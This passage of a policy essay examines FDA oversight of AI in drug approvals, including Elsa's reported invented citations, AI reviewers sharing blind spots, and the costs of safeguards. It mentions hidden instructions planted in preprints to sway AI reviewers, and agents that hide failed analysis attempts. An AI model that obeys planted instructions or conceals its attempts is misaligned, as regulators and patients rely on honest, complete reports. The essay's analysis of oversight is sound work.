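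Together these studies suggest that rushing at the end of a review is worse than reviewing quickly. An AI tool that finds the relevant tables in the first week could therefore make a review both faster and safer. A target of one or two months is more worrying, because the whole review would then be as close to the deadline as the near-deadline approvals in Carpenter's study. A reviewer who finds in week five that an agent tried 400 models would have little time to ask for the log.

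Precise measurements of outside pressure on the FDA are unlikely. RAPS's *Study highlights difficulty of measuring non-clinical factors* describes research that found such influence complex to measure. Researchers who studied deadlines could look up the dates, but there is no date to look up for a commissioner's wish for good news or a reviewer's fear of seeming slow.

### Evidence promised for later

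Accelerated approval offers a different test, which is whether sponsors deliver evidence after their drugs are approved. Since 1992 the FDA has approved some drugs for serious diseases based on their effect on a surrogate endpoint, such as tumour shrinkage, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The sponsor must then normally run a confirmatory trial.

The inspector general of the US health department reported in 2022 that 104 of 278 accelerated approvals still had incomplete confirmatory trials, and 35 of those 104 had at least one trial past its planned completion date. A late trial isn't always the sponsor's fault, since patients have less reason to join a trial of a drug their doctor can already prescribe.

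Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, examined 46 uses of cancer drugs with at least five years of follow-up after accelerated approval. Confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for 20 of them (43%). The FDA had converted 29 (63%) to regular approval, so it accepted less direct evidence for at least nine. Companies had withdrawn ten, and seven were still pending.

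Withdrawal can take years if the company resists. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. A large confirmatory trial found in 2019 that it didn't work, but the FDA didn't withdraw approval until 2023. In December 2022, Congress passed a law that lets the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval and makes withdrawal quicker.

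The programme's failures are a reason not to accept an AI model now in return for validation later. Supporters can fairly say that it also brought effective cancer and HIV drugs to patients years earlier, and that some failures are unavoidable when regulators act before the evidence is complete. If Drug B's manufacturer wants to start using its camera before testing it on a new kind of glass, the regulator should at least require the test to have started and set a date on which the camera returns to a supporting role if there is still no result.

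### A regulator short of people

All the replies to the erosion argument depend on a competent reviewer having time to examine the evidence. In March 2025 the US health department announced it would cut about 3,500 jobs at the FDA. It said the cuts would spare drug reviewers and inspectors, but they rely on colleagues who write policy, run computer systems and organise meetings. Medical Economics' *FDA leadership in flux* (2026) reports that many senior career officials have also left since the second Trump administration began.

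Makary resigned in May 2026. According to PBS, he had failed to win the staff's confidence after the layoffs and several controversies in which politics seemed to override the agency's science. The White House withdrew its nominee to replace him, Heidi Overton, in November (Scripps News, *White House pulls FDA nominee Heidi Overton after wavering support*, 2026). Kyle Diamantas, who had been acting commissioner since May, then resigned, effective 4 December. Sara Brenner will take over as acting commissioner (Bascom and Cooper, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*, 2026). She will be the third person to lead the agency this year.

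Career scientists normally rate the risk of a sponsor's model, and they can continue to do so under any commissioner. For AI submissions, turnover below the commissioner probably does more harm than turnover at the top. Two directors of the drug centre left within about a month of each other at the end of 2025. Roderick Wong, who runs a biotech hedge fund, told HealthDay that Makary was accountable for being unable to keep someone in that job. The chief AI officer, Jeremy Walsh, has also left.

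Much of what FDA reviewers have learned about where pharmacometric models fail never gets into guidance, and the agency could lose similar knowledge about AI. If the reviewers who saw the first thousand AI submissions leave, their successors will have to learn the same lessons from later ones, and sponsors will more easily win acceptance for arguments that earlier reviewers had rejected.

### Elsa and the FDA's agents

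The FDA hopes AI can make up for some of the missing staff hours. In June 2025 it gave staff Elsa, a language-model assistant that summarises reports of side effects, compares labels and helps write code. One reviewer in an earlier trial of the technology said it did in minutes what used to take three days. The agency offered this as a testimonial, but one reviewer's impression is little evidence of accuracy.

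CNN reported in July 2025 that some FDA employees had seen Elsa cite studies that didn't exist or misrepresent real ones. Walsh acknowledged that it could make things up, as other language models do, and the agency said staff didn't have to use it. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the 2025 complaints are poor evidence of today's error rate. The agency could measure the current rate on its own documents and publish it.

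In December 2025 the FDA announced that it would also give staff AI agents for work that includes inspections and pre-approval reviews. It made their use optional and said more than 70% of staff had already tried Elsa. Bilodeau cites a count by the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, in which the number of AI uses the FDA reported rose 148% from 2024 to 2025.

The FDA's draft guidance covers sponsors' models, but the same reasoning works for the agency's own model, Elsa. Its influence is low when a reviewer uses it to find a table and then reads the table, but high when the reviewer reads only its summary of 3,000 side-effect reports, where a missed cluster of liver failures could harm many people. Relying on the summary requires a measured error rate for that particular task, and an impressive demonstration of finding tables wouldn't count as evidence that the summaries are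 reliable.

### When AI checks AI

Suppose a sponsor uses an AI agent to analyse a trial and write the report, and a reviewer then uses an AI assistant to read it. Whether the reviewer does better with the assistant than alone depends on how the reviewer works with it and on whether the two AI systems make the same mistakes.

In a hypothetical set of 100 reports that each contain one serious error, a human reviewer working alone catches 70 of the errors and an AI assistant catches 80. If the assistant's misses are unrelated to the reviewer's, the two together catch 94. But if the reviewer reads mainly what the assistant flags, and so notices only a quarter of the errors it misses, the total falls to 85. If the assistant also shares the blind spots of the agent that wrote the reports, it might catch only 40, and the pair would catch 55, fewer than the reviewer caught alone.

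Shared blind spots are a realistic concern because only a few companies make the leading models. According to press reports, Elsa ran at its launch on Anthropic's Claude, the same family of models that Novo Nordisk used to draft its trial reports. Whatever leads a model to produce flawed reasoning in a draft may also lead an assistant from the same family to accept it.

Sponsors could also tailor their submissions to AI reviewers. Nikkei found in 2025 that researchers had hidden instructions in 17 scientific preprints, telling AI reviewers to give a positive verdict. A drug company would be foolish to try this, but it could legally run its own AI reviewer on a draft and revise until the objections stopped. Some of those revisions would fix real problems and others would only change the wording, and the FDA can't easily tell which from the final text.

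AI is a much better check when the regulator's agent repeats the analysis without seeing the sponsor's report, because persuasive wording then has no effect. A person would still have to look into any differences between the two results.

### The pilot for early trials

The FDA also plans to encourage the use of AI in trials directly. In an April notice, *AI-Enabled Optimization of Early-Phase Clinical Trials Pilot Program; Request for Information* (2026), the agency proposed recruiting sponsors of early trials and studying how AI affects dose selection, safety monitoring and the decision to continue or stop. The example it gives of such a decision is whether a Phase 1 study may proceed, which is a regulatory decision. MedPage Today reports that the FDA planned to choose participants in August. The agency had also announced two trials that report results and safety signals to it in real time.

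According to the notice, the FDA will apply the considerations in its January 2025 draft. The draft may therefore shape practice through the pilot before the FDA finalizes it. In *FDA's AI in Early Phase Clinical Trials RFI* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring similarly treats the notice as an early sign of where guidance may be heading.

Much depends on what the FDA measures. It asked for ideas on both speed and quality, including how to measure whether better early decisions reduced late-stage failures. In a pilot, the FDA can measure the time between Phase 1 and Phase 2 within a year or two, but a drug that moves forward now may not fail in Phase 3 until 2030. Unless the FDA commits to following these drugs, the first results will be almost entirely about speed.

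The agency also asked how to assess whether AI-supported decisions agree with traditional ones. Agreement is quick to measure but is weak evidence of which decision was right. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, so traditional early decisions are a weak standard. A better design would record the AI's recommendation and the team's own decision separately before comparing them, then track which did better as results came in.

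In the comments, the Duke-Margolis health policy institute asked for a few consistent metrics covering the AI system's validity as well as efficiency, according to RAPS's *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials*. The institute also wanted the FDA to share what it learned with companies outside the pilot. BIO, the biotechnology industry's trade group, raised the issues of disclosing AI use and being able to audit it.

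A proposal from Unlearn, the company behind PROCOVA, shows why validity belongs on that list. *Our response to the FDA's pilot on AI in early-phase trials* (2026) suggests using "digital twins", which are AI predictions of how participants would have done on the control treatment or standard care, as benchmarks. Such benchmarks could be useful because early trials often have no control group. But a trial without a control group lacks the randomisation that protects PROCOVA from a model's errors. That may be tolerable when a company is deciding whether to spend its own money on Phase 2, but it would be much less so if the same comparison later became part of the evidence for approval.

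RAPS's *HHS and FDA propose clinical trial reforms to expedite drug development* describes a separate pilot to speed up applications to begin first human trials. Research institutions would work with sponsors to develop and review trial protocols before the FDA sees them. The FDA would accept parts of an application as the sponsor finished them, which could give reviewers more time with a dose-prediction model if the sponsor sends the model first. The institutions have to meet conflict-of-interest requirements, which will matter because an institution that hopes to run the trial has a reason to favor the protocol.

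### One trial instead of two

The FDA's revised draft *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (June 2026) explains how a sponsor can show that a drug works with one trial plus confirmatory evidence. For decades the agency usually expected two adequate and well-controlled trials, although it approved many drugs on one. The draft doesn't mention AI.

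The draft describes two main ways to do this. A sponsor can combine a good but ordinary trial with strong confirmatory evidence, which would generally come from trials of the same drug in a related disease or of similar drugs. If no such evidence exists, the trial has to be highly persuasive, with a meaningful endpoint, consistent results across subgroups and little missing data. Information from early trials may then be enough to confirm it.

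Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), a law firm advisory, calls this the new default and suggests that the FDA may now have to justify asking for a second trial. The draft still allows FDA divisions to recommend more than one trial, for instance if the first wasn't representative or was too small to judge safety. But the sponsor can respond with a different single-trial design, so the firm seems right that the FDA may have to make the case for a second trial.

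The legal standard hasn't changed. The statute already allowed approval on one trial with confirmatory evidence, and the draft is nonbinding. In practice, the risk of approving a useless drug depends on how likely the drug was to work before the trial, as the FDA itself points out. If p is that probability, the share of positive results that are false is:

(1 − p) × false positive rate / [(1 − p) × false positive rate + p × power]

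The table assumes that each trial has 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of detecting a drug that works. At the usual one-sided significance level of 0.025, 1 in 40 useless drugs passes a single trial. The draft allows a looser level in some circumstances, such as serious diseases without good treatments, and the middle column uses 0.05 as an example.

| Chance that the drug works, before the trial | One trial at 0.025 | One trial at 0.05 | Two trials at 0.025 |
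|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% false | 33% false | 0.7% false |
| 50% | 2.7% false | 5.3% false | 0.08% false |
| 80% | 0.7% false | 1.4% false | 0.02% false |

When a drug is unlikely to work, dropping the second trial makes the result much less reliable. The FDA recognises this and says it may expect a stricter significance level when earlier evidence is weak. The table also shows that one trial of a drug with an 80% chance of working is as reliable as two trials of a drug with a 10% chance. To replace the second trial of the 10% drug, confirmatory evidence must therefore raise the drug's chance of working to 80%, which multiplies the odds by 36.

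Related trials of a similar drug might do that. In some circumstances, the FDA will also consider evidence about the drug's mechanism and data on how the disease develops without treatment. Sponsors could use AI to produce both, for example by having a language model extract disease histories from thousands of medical records. Such a model would considerably influence the approval, and its sponsor would need to rate and test it accordingly. Because the effectiveness draft doesn't refer to the AI draft, a review team has to make that connection itself.

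A second trial also protects against the choices an agent makes in analyzing the first. If an agent tries hundreds of analyses on one trial and finds a striking result by chance, the same analysis of a new trial will usually find nothing. With a single trial, the main protection is to fix the analysis in advance. The draft supports this by calling for a primary analysis specified in enough detail for someone else to reproduce the results.

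Two trials don't protect against an error in software that reads the biopsies in both, because both will be wrong in the same way. The FDA makes the same point about precisely replicated trials in general, and suggests that two trials of different designs may be more persuasive. A sponsor with only one trial could apply the same idea by having pathologists read a sample of the biopsies without the software.

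The draft therefore leaves the legal standard unchanged but removes some of the extra evidence that used to expose mistakes, so the credibility of any AI model used in the remaining trial matters more. Fewer trials also usually mean fewer people exposed to the drug, and the FDA warns that a trial large enough to show a benefit may be too small to show that the drug is safe.

### What safeguards would cost

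Most proposals for making the standards harder to weaken are versions of four measures. The costs below are rough judgements, because nobody has tried any of these measures across all drug submissions.

| Safeguard | Cost | Would catch | Would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding disclosure of AI use | Low for each submission, but needs a new rule or law | Uses that a sponsor calls operational or doesn't mention | Weak tests that a sponsor discloses honestly |
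| Independent rerun | Moderate, mostly expert time and access to data | Coding errors, results that depend on a lucky run | Faulty data, mistakes that both teams make |
| Audit at the company | High for each visit | Missing logs, leaked test data, hidden attempts | Anything at companies that nobody visits |
| Registry of submitted models | Moderate to set up, then low | Test sets used repeatedly, models that failed elsewhere | Models that sponsors never register |

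Disclosure should come first because the other three depend on it. A reviewer can't rerun an agent, and an inspector can't ask for its log, if neither knows that it exists. A short rule could require sponsors to state which analyses an AI system performed or wrote, which version of the system they used, and who checked the output. Companies will object, with some reason, that almost every document now involves some AI. A rule that covered spelling corrections would give reviewers too many useless declarations, so it should apply only where AI could have changed a number, an exclusion or a conclusion.

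Reruns are becoming cheaper as agents take over the modelling. Most of the expense is now in preparing the data and having an expert interpret the differences. A regulator could reserve reruns for high-risk models and for single trials that provide the main evidence of benefit. It could also let a sponsor pay an independent laboratory to do the rerun, but the laboratory should report directly to the regulator, since a company that chooses and pays its own checker can look for a lenient one.

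Audits work mainly by deterrence, which is stronger for large companies because they make more submissions. If inspectors audit a random 5% of submissions with AI-generated evidence, a company that makes ten has a 40% chance of at least one audit, while a company that makes one has a 5% chance. Start-ups also have less reputation to protect, so it would be sensible to audit a larger share of submissions from first-time sponsors, even though they will complain that this is unfair.

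A registry would list each model with its context of use, its risk rating, its test results and the regulator's decision. Reviewers could then see that a sponsor had rated the same model "medium" in one submission and "high" in another, or that a test set was being used for the sixth time. Companies would resist publishing details that help competitors, but a confidential registry shared among regulators would still allow most of these checks.

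Drug trials show how a registry can work and how it can fail. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials*, Turner and colleagues (2008) compared the medical literature with the FDA's files on 74 trials. The FDA considered 38 of them positive, and companies published 37 of those. Of the other 36, only three appeared in journals as clearly not positive. Researchers could count the missing trials only because the agency had a complete list.

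Keeping such a list complete takes enforcement. American law has required many sponsors to post trial results on a public registry since 2007. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, found that sponsors had met the one-year deadline for only 41% of the trials whose results were due. The law allowed large daily fines, but at that time the government had never imposed one.
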